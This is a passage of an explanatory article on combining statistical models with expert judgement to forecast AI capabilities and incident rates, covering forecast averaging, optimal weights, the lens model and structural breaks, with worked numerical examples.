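# Forecasting AI capability trends and incident rates with statistical models and expert judgement

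## What is being forecast, and how a model can be paired with experts

AI forecasters estimate, in numbers, how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be at a future date and how many safety incidents will involve them. They mainly use statistical models fitted to past data, such as a line through several years of test results, and the judgement of people who know the field or have forecast well before. An organisation can rely on either or pair them, as companies and economists have done for decades. It is an open question whether pairing them produces better AI forecasts than using either alone, and the answer probably depends on whether AI progress continues to follow the pattern in the past data.

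The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts by AI experts and by superforecasters, who are people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Both groups forecast a measure published by the research organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5.

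Suppose an analyst fits a trend to recent systems only and finds that the record doubles every four months. At that pace, the record would grow to about 6.4 hours between the opening of the survey and 31 December. If she instead goes back several years and finds a doubling every seven months, she gets 3.4 hours, which agrees with the experts' forecast. A team that builds tests for AI systems has to decide well ahead how long its hardest tasks should be. If it plans on 3.4 hours and the record reaches 6.4, the new test will be too easy by the time it is ready. The team can use the experts' figure, the trend's figure or something in between, but it needs a reason for its choice.

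### The two targets

Capability means what an AI system can do. The most familiar measure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and the score is the percentage solved. This score cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through past scores must eventually fail. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, 0 stands for the starting code and 1 for a strong human solution, but a system can score above 1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of a survey of 421 people, gives an estimated ceiling of about 1.82 for RE-Bench. Some respondents forecast higher scores, apparently without considering that there was a ceiling.

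A time horizon has no ceiling of this kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR would predict a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the system can manage, not how long the system works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 80% horizon in the survey sets a stricter standard, so it is shorter for the same system. Both become imprecise at the top of the range because METR has few long tasks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

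Composite indices put many benchmarks on one scale. In January 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index drew on 37 benchmarks. Cotra noted in an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence that the top score was then 154 and growing by 15.5 points a year. The points have no meaning by themselves, but a forecast of the index implies a forecast for each benchmark in it. For example, Cotra takes an index score of 169 to correspond to about 85% on the original three tiers of FrontierMath.

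Forecasts of safety incidents predict counts and rates. An incident count is the number of AI incidents that a source recorded over a period. An incident rate is that count divided by exposure, the amount of AI use during which an incident could have occurred. If AI use and recorded incidents both double, the rate stays the same. Both measures also depend on how completely the source records incidents.

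### A model of the world or a model of the expert

Writers on forecasting use "model" in two senses. An environment model is a statistical model fitted to past outcomes and the measurable factors that predict them, such as a regression of benchmark scores on release date. A model of the judge is a statistical model fitted to an expert's past forecasts, a method also called judgmental bootstrapping. To build one, an analyst might give an expert the release dates of fifty imaginary AI systems and the computing power behind each, then ask her to forecast their scores. A regression of her forecasts on those two factors estimates how much weight she gives each. The analyst can then use these weights to forecast scores for new systems without asking the expert again.

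A model of the judge and an environment model are easy to confuse because they use the same arithmetic and may use the same predictors, but the first is fitted to an expert's judgements and the second to outcomes. A model of the judge can make an expert more consistent, but if she misjudges how much computing power matters, the model reproduces her mistake. Its main advantage is that it needs no outcomes. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues describe work that uses it in domains where outcome data do not exist. AI benchmarks do have outcomes, often several years of them, and an environment model adds those to the forecast alongside the expert's beliefs. The question of how to pair a model with experts concerns environment models, so "model" alone means an environment model from here on.

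### Four pairings

Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 empirical studies and distinguished five procedures. Two of these feed expert judgement into a model and differ mainly in the kind of model, so there are four basic pairings.

The simplest way to pair a model with experts is to average two independent forecasts. The test-building team would average the experts' 3.4 hours and the trend's 6.4 and plan on 4.9. A combination is any forecast computed from a model's forecast and a human one by a fixed rule, which can give one side more weight. Armstrong and Collopy recommend starting with equal weights. They add that anyone who uses unequal weights should set them in advance and base them on research findings, since the experts involved are poor judges of how much weight their own forecasts should get.

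Averaging helps only if the two forecasts contain different information, and with AI they often do not. Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026 was 169. The top score plus one year of growth at the past rate is 169.5, so averaging her forecast with the trend would change almost nothing. The same thing happens with professional forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide. He started from a baseline of 0.27% for late 2024, looked at the evidence on growth and settled on roughly a doubling every year, which gave him 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert gave 7.3% for 2027. Averaging that figure with a trend would add a second view, but averaging in Mayland's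 would add little because his forecast is mostly a trend extrapolation already.

In judgmental adjustment, an expert sees the model's forecast and changes it. Cotra did this with the 50% time horizon in January 2026. The pace of 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised that to 24 because progress might recently have sped up. By February she thought 24 was much too low. The danger in adjustment is double counting, as when an expert adds hours for the speed-up to a trend the analyst has already fitted to the recent, faster period. Armstrong and Collopy suggested that experts could state their adjustment before they see the model's forecast, but knew of no test of the idea.

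Expert estimates can also be inputs to the model. An expert who believes that the doubling time is between four and eight months can supply that range as a prior, a probability distribution that the model then updates with data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a model that combines judgement and data. The project forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had measured new systems and partly because he and a colleague had revised some of their own estimates.

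The remaining way to pair a model with experts is to show forecasters the model's output before they give their final answer. For example, a panellist with 3.4 hours in mind sees the trend's forecast of 6.4 hours and answers 4.5. The answer may be the same as if the panellist had adjusted the model's forecast, but here the panellist starts from their own view. In the version Armstrong and Collopy describe, the expert writes that view down before seeing the model's output. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel comes close to this, since panellists receive background material and a historical baseline with the question, but they have to extrapolate from the baseline themselves.

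Armstrong and Collopy concluded that judgement helps most as an input to a model and least as a revision of the model's output. They acknowledged that the studies they reviewed were too few to combine quantitatively and that many did not report the conditions in which they were run.

### How forecasts are scored

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. The survey that Epoch AI reviewed asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels that it assigns to its own models during 2025. The median respondent gave 60% for a rise in cybersecurity and 30% for a rise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and both rises happened:

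(0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The average for these two questions is 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. A third question, on model autonomy, had a median of 65% and also resolved yes, which lowers the average to 0.258. Because one question can change the average this much, a comparison of forecasting methods on three questions would mean very little.

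A forecaster gets the best Brier score, on average, by stating the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 70% chance, her expected score for an answer of p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 0.7. Some recent results use a rescaled version called the Brier Index. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the index runs from 0 to 100%, with 50% for always answering 50% and 100% for perfect foresight, and it leaves rankings unchanged.

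Forecasts of benchmark scores should be judged by absolute error, the difference between forecast and outcome in percentage points. The median respondent forecast a best score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual best was 40.7%, an error of 0.7 points. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, the forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%, an error of 20 points.

Absolute error works badly for quantities that grow by multiples. The same respondents forecast $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the outcome was $30.4 billion, so they were too low by a factor of 1.9. A forecast that was too high by the same factor would have been about $58 billion, and its absolute error would have been $27 billion instead of $14 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors are the same size. The respondents' error is log₂(30.4/16),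 or about 0.93, which means their forecast was a little less than one doubling too low. Time horizons should also be measured on a logarithmic scale, and this changes how they are averaged. The midpoint of 3.4 and 6.4 hours on that scale is about 4.7 hours, slightly below the plain average of 4.9.

### Stability

A fitted trend is useful for forecasting only if there is stability, meaning that the relationship between the predictors and the outcome stays much as it was in the data. A commuter who has timed her drive for a year can predict tomorrow's drive from the hour she leaves. If the city then closes a bridge on her route, her formula will be off by twenty minutes every morning until she collects new timings and refits it. Statisticians call a lasting change like this a structural break. A neighbour who has read about the closure has off-model knowledge, which is information the model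 does not use. Her formula would be more accurate than his guess on an ordinary morning, but after the closure his guess is more accurate until she refits the formula.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the ecologist Paul Ehrlich that the real prices of five metals would not rise over ten years. Prices had been rising, but Simon won on all five metals. Armstrong and Collopy later compared two ways of forecasting the price of chromium. Extending the recent trend gave a steep increase. The other procedure used the judgement that long-run forces, such as better extraction and substitutes, push metal prices down, and its forecast rose briefly and then fell. They published the comparison in 1998, when the outcome was already known, so it shows how the procedure works but does not test it.

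The knowledge an expert adds to a model can be quite ordinary. Mayland also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027. He read the rules of the institute that awards the prize and found that two years must pass between publication and recognition, which no trend in mathematics benchmarks would have revealed. He therefore forecast 2% for 2027, against 40% for 2030. But experts do not always improve on a trend. Fildes and colleagues point out that people can detect a disruption that makes a model's constants obsolete, but tend to flatten long-run trends and give ranges that are too narrow. Flattening is a serious fault when the quantity keeps doubling.

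### What a fair test needs

A researcher who wants to know whether pairing a model with experts helps has to give both the same questions. For example, a trend fitted to the 50% time horizon cannot be compared with a panel's forecast of the 80% horizon.

The forecasts must also date from the same day. In December 2024, while the survey of 421 people was open, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Cotra had answered about a week earlier, so a model fitted after the announcement would have had an advantage over her unrelated to method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey of the same panel that later forecast METR's 80% horizon. The median expert forecast that the best 2026 score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark,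 would be 14%, and soon after the survey closed a new OpenAI model reached 33%. The last panellists to answer the 2026 METR question could use a result that the first could not, because METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

Finally, the researcher has to score the model alone, the experts alone and the pairing. If she scores only the experts and the pairing, she may see an improvement even though the model alone was more accurate than either. Armstrong and Collopy similarly recommend recording every adjustment to a forecast and comparing accuracy with and without it.

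No published study of AI forecasts appears to meet all of these requirements, partly because few forecasting questions about AI have known answers yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by researchers, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The most direct comparisons of models, experts and their combinations therefore come from business and economics, where outcomes become known every month or quarter.

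## Why averaging a model and an expert can reduce error

The mathematical case for averaging two forecasts is the same for AI as for airline traffic. Bates and Granger (1969) made this case using two statistical forecasts of the miles that airline passengers flew in each month of 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the errors. Over the twelve months, exponential smoothing had a mean squared error of 196 and a Box-Jenkins model had 188. Their plain average had 150, a fifth less than the better of the two. In July, for example, exponential smoothing was 24 too high and the Box-Jenkins model was 10 too low, so their average was 7 too high.

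Both of these forecasts came from models, but the algebra holds for any pair of forecasts. Pairing a model with an expert instead of another model changes how large the errors are and how often they are in the same direction.

### The error of a weighted average

Suppose a model and an expert forecast the same quantity many times, and both are unbiased, meaning that each one's errors average out to zero. Let s1 be the standard deviation of the model's errors, which is roughly their typical size, and s2 that of the expert's. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if the model's error doesn't help predict the expert's, and close to 1 if the two nearly always miss in the same direction and by proportionate amounts.

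If an analyst gives the model a weight of w and the expert the remaining 1 − w, the error of the combination is w times the model's error plus 1 − w times the expert's. Its variance is

w²s1² + (1 − w)²s2² + 2w(1 − w)ρs1s2

For an unbiased forecast, the variance equals the mean squared error, so lower variance is better. Averaging helps because the weights are fractions and the formula squares them. At w = ½, each forecast contributes only a quarter of its own variance. When the errors are positively correlated, the last term offsets part of this reduction.

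Van Dijk and Franses (2019), in *Combining expert-adjusted forecasts*, set the derivative of this expression to zero and obtain the weight on the model that makes the variance as small as possible:

w* = (s2² − ρs1s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2ρs1s2)

At that weight the variance is

s1²s2²(1 − ρ²) / (s1² + s2² − 2ρs1s2)

With the optimal weight, the error variance of the average is never larger than that of the better forecast. If the model and the expert are equally accurate, the optimal weight is one half, whatever the correlation between their errors.

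### When the plain average is good enough

An analyst who does not know the optimal weight can still use the plain average, whose variance is (s1² + s2² + 2ρs1s2)/4. To compare it with the better forecast, call the better forecast's standard deviation s and the worse one's ks, so that k is the larger deviation divided by the smaller. The average then has a variance of s²(1 + k² + 2ρk)/4. That is below s² when

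k² + 2ρk < 3

or, solved for k, when k is less than √(3 + ρ²) − ρ. The airline forecasts meet the condition easily. Their k is about 1.02 and the correlation of their errors about 0.56, which gives 2.2.

For an AI example, take the team from the previous section, which has to plan the length of its hardest test tasks. It measures errors in doublings, a sensible unit for a time horizon. Suppose the trend's forecasts have a typical error of 0.8 doublings and the experts' 1.0, so k is 1.25. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the correlation.

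| Correlation of errors | Largest k at which the plain average beats the better forecast | Typical error of the plain average | Optimal weight on the trend | Typical error at the optimal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.64 | 61% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.78 | 71% | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.85 | 100% | 0.80 |

If the errors are unrelated, the plain average cuts the typical error from 0.80 to 0.64 doublings. With a correlation of 0.5 the gain almost vanishes, and with 0.8 the team would do better to use the trend alone. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues note in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both optimal weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is smaller than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 0.8. Above that, the optimal weight on the experts is negative, so the team would have to move its forecast away from theirs, which few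 planners would do on the basis of an estimated correlation.

The correlation between trend errors and expert errors on AI questions is unknown because few of the questions have answers yet. It could well be high, since some forecasters' predictions, such as Cotra's for the Epoch Capabilities Index, fall almost exactly on the trend. As the correlation approaches 1, the limit on k also approaches 1, and the largest possible gain from averaging approaches zero.

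### Bracketing

Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, say that two estimates bracket the truth when they fall on different sides of it. The experts' forecast is 3.4 hours and the trend's is 6.4, so their average is 4.9. If the record turns out to be 5 hours, the two forecasts bracket it and miss by 1.6 and 1.4 hours, while the average misses by 0.1. If the record is 8 hours, both forecasts are too low. They miss by 4.6 and 1.6 hours, and the average misses by 3.1, the same error the team could expect from choosing between them by coin toss.

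When two forecasts bracket the truth, the absolute error of their average is smaller than the mean of their absolute errors, but the average can still be less accurate than the better forecast. If the record is 6 hours, for example, the forecasts bracket it, but the trend misses by 0.4 hours and the average by 1.1. For this pair, the average is the most accurate of the three only if the record falls between 4.15 and 5.65 hours.

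The two airline forecasts fell on opposite sides of the true value in five of the twelve months. Those months account for about 94% of the reduction in squared error relative to the mean of the two methods' squared errors, and July alone accounts for more than half of the reduction. Without July, the average's mean squared error would have been 159, close to the 162 for exponential smoothing. Much of the support for averaging in this example, which started the field, therefore comes from one month.

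Correlated errors make two forecasts less likely to bracket the truth, with one too high and the other too low. If both sets of errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the forecasts bracket the truth half the time at a correlation of 0, a third of the time at 0.5 and a fifth of the time at 0.8. A shared bias also makes bracketing rarer. If the experts and the trend are both too low, as the survey respondents were on Cybench, any average of the two will also be too low.

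People tend to underrate averaging. In Larrick and Soll's experiments, many participants expected the average of two people's estimates to be no more accurate than one of the two picked at random. Fewer made this mistake when they saw or assumed that the two estimates more often fell on opposite sides of the true value.

### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

An analyst never knows s1, s2 and ρ exactly. Bates and Granger calculated their weights from each method's past errors. Economists have since tried many refinements, but have repeatedly found that the plain average does as well or better, a result Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. The economist Elliott points out that Bates and Granger had already noticed how well plain averages performed.

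Claeskens and colleagues explain the puzzle by the cost of estimation. The usual derivation treats the optimal weight as a fixed number, but an analyst who estimates it from a different stretch of past data will get a different weight. If the estimate is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, the extra variance in the combination is

(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the difference between the two forecasts)

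Equal weights avoid the error that comes from estimating the weights, but they usually aren't optimal. If the optimal weight is w*, using ½ instead increases the error variance by (w* − ½)² times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Estimating the weights therefore helps only if the estimate's typical error is smaller than the distance between w* and ½.

In the invented example with a correlation of 0.5, the optimal weight on the trend is 0.71, so an estimated weight must fall within about 0.21 of that to do better than equal weights. By the standard regression formula, the team would need roughly fifteen past forecasts from each side to match equal weights, or fifteen years of records if it forecasts once a year. In the airline example, the optimal weight on exponential smoothing is 0.475, which lowers the mean squared error from 150.0 to 149.9. By the same formula,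 an analyst would need more than a century of monthly errors before an estimated weight did better than equal weights.

These calculations are optimistic, because analysts usually estimate the weights from data that also shaped the forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even when both forecasts are unbiased, and that it can be less accurate than either. They also discuss advice that Smith and Wallis drew from simulations in 2009, which is that analysts who still want to estimate the weights should ignore the correlation and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. In the invented example, this gives the trend a weight of 61% at any correlation.

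*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds structural breaks to estimation error as an explanation, since they can make weights fitted to one period wrong for the next. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites Elliott's finding that the largest possible gain from optimal weights is often too small to offset the estimation error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) demonstrates that standard tests of forecast accuracy can hardly distinguish between two sets of weights, so a null result is weak evidence that they are equally good.

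This supports Armstrong and Collopy's advice to start from equal weights, and the rule of 50% model and 50% manager in the title of Blattberg and Hoch's 1990 paper. But when k is well above the limit, as with a good model and a poor expert, even a rough unequal weight set in advance will do better than equal weights.

### What the expert adds

So far the correlation between the errors has been a given. Psychologists have a way of connecting it to what an expert knows, the lens model equation. It goes back to Egon Brunswik, who pictured people as viewing things they cannot observe directly through a lens of cues, such as the number of floors from which a tourist guesses a skyscraper's height. A researcher fits two regressions to the same cues. One predicts the outcome and is an environment model; the other predicts the expert's forecasts and is a model of the judge. The equation, which Scholten,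 Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, set out with slightly different symbols, is

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the expert's forecasts and the outcomes, which psychologists call achievement.
- Re is the correlation between the environment model's predictions and the outcomes. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
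- Rs is the correlation between the predictions of the model of the judge and the expert's actual forecasts. It measures how consistently she uses the cues.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high if she weights the cues much as the environment model does.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if she tends to go above her usual reading of the cues in the cases where the outcome is above the environment model's prediction.

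Achievement, the correlation between people's judgements and actual outcomes, varies widely. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a study in which three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their judgements and how long the patients lived was practically zero. In another study, thirteen executives, managers and sales staff predicted advertising sales for *Time* magazine, and the correlation with actual sales was 0.75.

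Suppose that an expert forecasts the benchmark scores of many AI systems, and that the cues are release date and computing power. Let Re be 0.7, Rs 0.8, G 0.9 and C 0.2. Then

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504
0.2 × 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.086
r = 0.504 + 0.086 ≈ 0.59

The expert is less accurate than the model, whose correlation with the outcomes is 0.7. But the 0.086 comes from something that the model does not use, and an analyst can extract it. She takes the expert's forecasts, subtracts what the model of the judge predicts, and keeps the remainder. By construction this remainder is uncorrelated with the cues, and so with the environment model's predictions. Its correlation with the outcomes is C·√(1 − Re²). When two predictors are uncorrelated with each other, the shares of variance they explain simply add up, so the model and the remainder together explain

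Re² + C²(1 − Re²) = 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.51 ≈ 0.51

of the variance in the scores, up from 0.49 for the model alone.

That figure is a maximum. An optimally weighted combination of the model's forecast and the expert's raw forecast explains about 0.505, because the raw forecast includes the expert's imperfect weighting of the cues as well as her extra knowledge. The plain average explains only about 0.48, which is worse than the model alone. With both forecasts scaled to be as accurate as possible, the correlation of their errors is 0.80 and k is 1.13, just above the limit of 1.11 for that correlation. An expert can thus know things the model does not capture and still make a plain average slightly less accurate than the model.

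The added share, C²(1 − Re²), grows when the model explains less and when the expert's extra knowledge, C, is better. Knowledge matters more because the formula squares it. If C were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the explained variance would rise from 0.49 to 0.62. With a weak model, where Re is 0.3, the same expert would raise it from 0.09 to 0.32. If C is zero, the expert adds nothing, however poor the model is. Experts are most useful where the model explains little and they know something valid that it leaves out, such as the two-year waiting period in the rules of the Millennium Prize.

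Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average C of only 0.08 from earlier research and drop the term from their own analysis. At that value, the expert in the example would raise the explained variance from 0.490 to 0.493. The 0.08 average probably understates what experts can add in practice, because many of the studies gave judges written profiles or case files built around the cues, which left them little else to use. An AI researcher who has heard about an unreleased system can use information beyond the cues.

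Part of C may also be knowledge that a better model could use. Scholten and colleagues note that C can differ from zero when a judge combines cues in ways that a linear regression misses. An expert who expects benchmark scores to flatten as they near 100% will seem well informed compared with a straight-line forecast, but her advantage shrinks once the analyst fits a curve with a ceiling.

### How large an adjustment should be

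Experts often adjust a model's forecast instead of making their own, and the same knowledge then has to justify the size of the adjustment. Van Dijk and Franses show that adjustments that average zero reduce the mean squared error only if their correlation with the model's errors is greater than v/2s, where v is the standard deviation of the adjustments and s is that of the errors. If an expert's adjustments are typically as large as the model's errors, the correlation has to be above 0.5 for them to help. If the correlation is 0.2, like the C in the example, her adjustments help only if their typical size is below 40% of the model's typical error, and they reduce the mean squared error most at 20%.

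Averaging experts' adjusted forecasts can reduce error even when each expert makes a model less accurate. Van Dijk and Franses consider two equally accurate models with unrelated errors and two experts who each adjust one model, raising its mean squared error by 10%. In their example, the average of the adjusted forecasts is still more accurate than the average of the original forecasts if the correlation between the adjustments is below −0.1. Their evidence from practice is thin. In four rounds of forecasts for US growth in 2013, a survey average was more accurate than the Federal Reserve's forecast in two and less accurate in two. AI experts who react to the same product launch are likely to adjust in the same direction, which removes this advantage.

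### The assumption behind the formulas

All of these calculations assume that past error patterns persist, because an analyst measures s1, s2, ρ, Re and C on forecasts with known outcomes and then applies them to forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown. Sometimes a pattern is stable enough to help correct later forecasts. The averaged airline forecasts were too high in every month from May to December, and Liu and Vasnev show that correcting each forecast by half of the previous month's error would have reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103. In a survey of US economic forecasters, though, they found that the benefit of such corrections had largely disappeared at a horizon of four quarters. Correcting for last year's error will therefore probably do little to improve forecasts of AI capabilities a year ahead.

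If the relationship between the predictors and the outcome changes, the model's errors can grow suddenly, and the old weights then give the model too much influence. Equal weights don't need to be estimated, but an analyst who uses them still assumes that neither the model nor the expert will become much less accurate than the other.

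## What a change in the underlying relationships does to a combination

A structural break can take four forms, and each harms a fitted model differently. An analyst might fit a trend to METR's time horizon, measured in doublings. In a level shift, the quantity jumps once and then grows at its old pace. If a new training method adds one doubling overnight, each quarterly forecast will be one doubling too low until she refits the trend. A change in growth rate does more harm because the error keeps growing. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a forecast at the old pace is 1.3 doublings too low after one year and 2.6 after two.

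The predictors that matter can change too. Suppose a forecaster regresses benchmark scores on the computing power used in training, and developers then start raising scores by letting systems reason for longer before they answer. Her forecasts will be too low for systems that reason at length but may stay accurate for the rest, so adding the same correction to every forecast won't fix them.

Finally, the way people measure the outcome can change. For example, a benchmark's publisher may remove faulty problems, or an incident database may start accepting reports in more languages. The recorded figure then moves even though the AI systems have not changed. In the data this looks just like a shift in level, but someone who has read the publisher's notes can identify the exact day it happened and may be able to convert the old figures to the new scale.

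### How much of a break an average survives

An invented example shows how a shift in level affects a combination of a model's forecasts and an expert's. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expert's have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two are independent. The shift leaves the model's forecasts too low by 0, 2 or 4. The expert's forecasts are too low by the same amount if she perceives none of the shift, are too low by half as much if she perceives half of it, and are unbiased if she perceives all of it.

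The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. The average of the two forecasts has a variance of (1 + 2.25)/4, or 0.81, and its bias is the mean of their biases. If there is a break of 2 and the expert perceives half of it, the model's forecast is too low by 2 and the expert's by 1. The average is then too low by 1.5, and its mean squared error is 0.81 + 2.25 = 3.06.

| Break | Share the expert perceives | Model | Expert | Average |
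|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | none | 5.00 | 6.25 | 4.81 |
| 2 | half | 5.00 | 3.25 | 3.06 |
| 2 | all | 5.00 | 2.25 | 1.81 |
| 4 | none | 17.00 | 18.25 | 16.81 |
| 4 | half | 17.00 | 6.25 | 9.81 |
| 4 | all | 17.00 | 2.25 | 4.81 |

After a break of 2, the average is the most accurate of the three forecasts, however much of the break the expert perceives. After a break of 4, it is more accurate than the expert's forecast only if she has missed the break entirely, in which case all three forecasts are bad. The expert becomes more accurate than the average once the break exceeds about 2.1 if she perceives half of it, or about 2.4 if she perceives all of it. Always averaging therefore protects a planner against moderate breaks. If the break is several times the model's usual error and the expert has seen it, the planner should drop the model until someone refits it.

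The direction of the expert's mistake matters as much as its size. Suppose the break is 4 and she overreacts, so her forecast is 2 too high instead of 2 too low. Her mean squared error is still 6.25, but the average is too low by only 1, and its mean squared error drops from 9.81 to 1.81.

Hendry and Clements (2004) argue in *Pooling of forecasts* that shifts in level help explain why averages can beat even the best single forecast. In one of their simulations, two models each used one of two related predictors, and one predictor jumped by a standard deviation just as the forecasts were due. When the predictors normally rose together, the model that used the shifted predictor overreacted and the other missed the shift. Averaging the two forecasts gave a mean squared error of 0.31, compared with 2.52 and 1.64 for the individual models. When the predictors normally moved in opposite directions,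 both forecasts were too low, and the average had an error of 1.94, which was worse than the better model's 1.64.

If the underlying relationships change after forecasters have published, their forecasts usually all miss in the same direction, as Hendry and Clements point out, so averaging them cannot cancel the errors.

Breaks can also make carefully chosen weights perform worse than equal ones. Hendry and Clements rework an example from Bates and Granger, in which a straight line and an exponential curve are used to forecast the yearly output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries. From 1950 to 1960 the line was more accurate. Its squared errors totalled about 23, compared with 71 for the curve. Output then began to rise faster, by about seven index points a year instead of four, and from 1961 to 1965 the totals were 238 for the line and 14 for the curve. An analyst who weighted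 each model by the inverse of its mean squared error up to 1960 would have given the line 75% of the weight. The squared errors of her combined forecast over the next five years would have totalled about 145, compared with 77 for equal weights.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding a model. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because the broken leg is decisive and so rare that the past data could not have shown its effect.

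The usual reply is that experts see reasons to override a model far too often. Armstrong and Collopy cite a review by Grove and Meehl of 136 studies that compared models with experts. The model was more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was more accurate in eight, and the other 64 were ties. Those studies covered many similar cases at one time instead of one series over many years, so they are only indirect evidence about breaks. A study by Weinberg, which Armstrong and Collopy also cite, is more relevant. Experts revised a model's forecasts for 15 arts performances and moved 12 in the right direction, but their changes were so large that the forecasts did not improve on average.

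In the invented example, suppose an expert declares a break of 4 and replaces the model's forecast with her own. If the break is real, the mean squared error falls by 14.75, from 17.00 to 2.25. If it isn't, the error rises by 17.25, from 1.00 to 18.25. Replacing the forecast therefore reduces the error on average only if at least 54% of her alarms are real. If the planner averages the two forecasts instead, the error falls by 12.19 when the break is real and rises by only 3.81 when it isn't, so 24% is enough. Averaging is the safer response to an alarm unless the expert has a good record of spotting breaks.

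Franses (2006), in *Formalizing judgemental adjustment of model-based forecasts*, lists some good reasons to adjust a model's forecast, such as a relationship that may not stay constant or a coming event that has never happened before. He also lists a bad reason, that a manager or minister finds the forecast unpleasant. In a small simulation, he applied various adjustment rules to a simple model of monthly US inflation. Adjusting every forecast gave very poor results, and small adjustments did better than large ones even where large ones seemed necessary. The rules stood in for experts, so the simulation can't show how well real people recognise when a relationship has changed.

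Franses recommends that forecasters keep a logbook of why and by how much they adjusted each forecast, as the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis has done since 1999. An organisation with such a record could count how often the exceptional circumstances an expert cited for adjusting a model's forecast turned out to be real.

### Why breaks also mislead experts

Experts learn from feedback, and a change in the underlying relationships makes their old feedback misleading. A forecaster who has learned over five years that large training runs bring large gains will keep expecting them after the relationship weakens. She needs new outcomes to correct her expectations, just as the analyst needs new data to refit the model. If she forecasts a year ahead, the first outcome arrives after a year, and by then she may have made several more forecasts that assume the old relationship. Poor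 records slow her down further, because she can't easily tell which of her earlier adjustments helped.

People also hold on to their first estimate. Armstrong and Collopy describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people made a forecast, saw a statistical one and then combined the two. The participants gave too much weight to their own forecast, even when told how inaccurate it had been and how reliable the statistical one was.

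If an expert bases her first estimate on the same history as the model, her errors will resemble the model's. Suppose that, for every forecast in the invented example, a break shifts the outcome by 2, with up and down equally likely. If the expert notices none of these breaks, the correlation between her errors and the model's rises from 0 to 0.72. Most of the benefit of averaging disappears, although her judgement is otherwise as independent as before.

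Experts probably cope better with a shift in level than with a change in growth rate. In their review, Armstrong and Collopy conclude that people are better at judging where a quantity stands now than at predicting how it will change, and after a change in growth rate experts have to project the new pace forward. Armstrong and Collopy also suggest giving judgement more weight after a disruption if the experts know its causes and have had good feedback on their forecasts. AI forecasters often know the causes, but few of their forecasts have been scored.

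### Repairing the model

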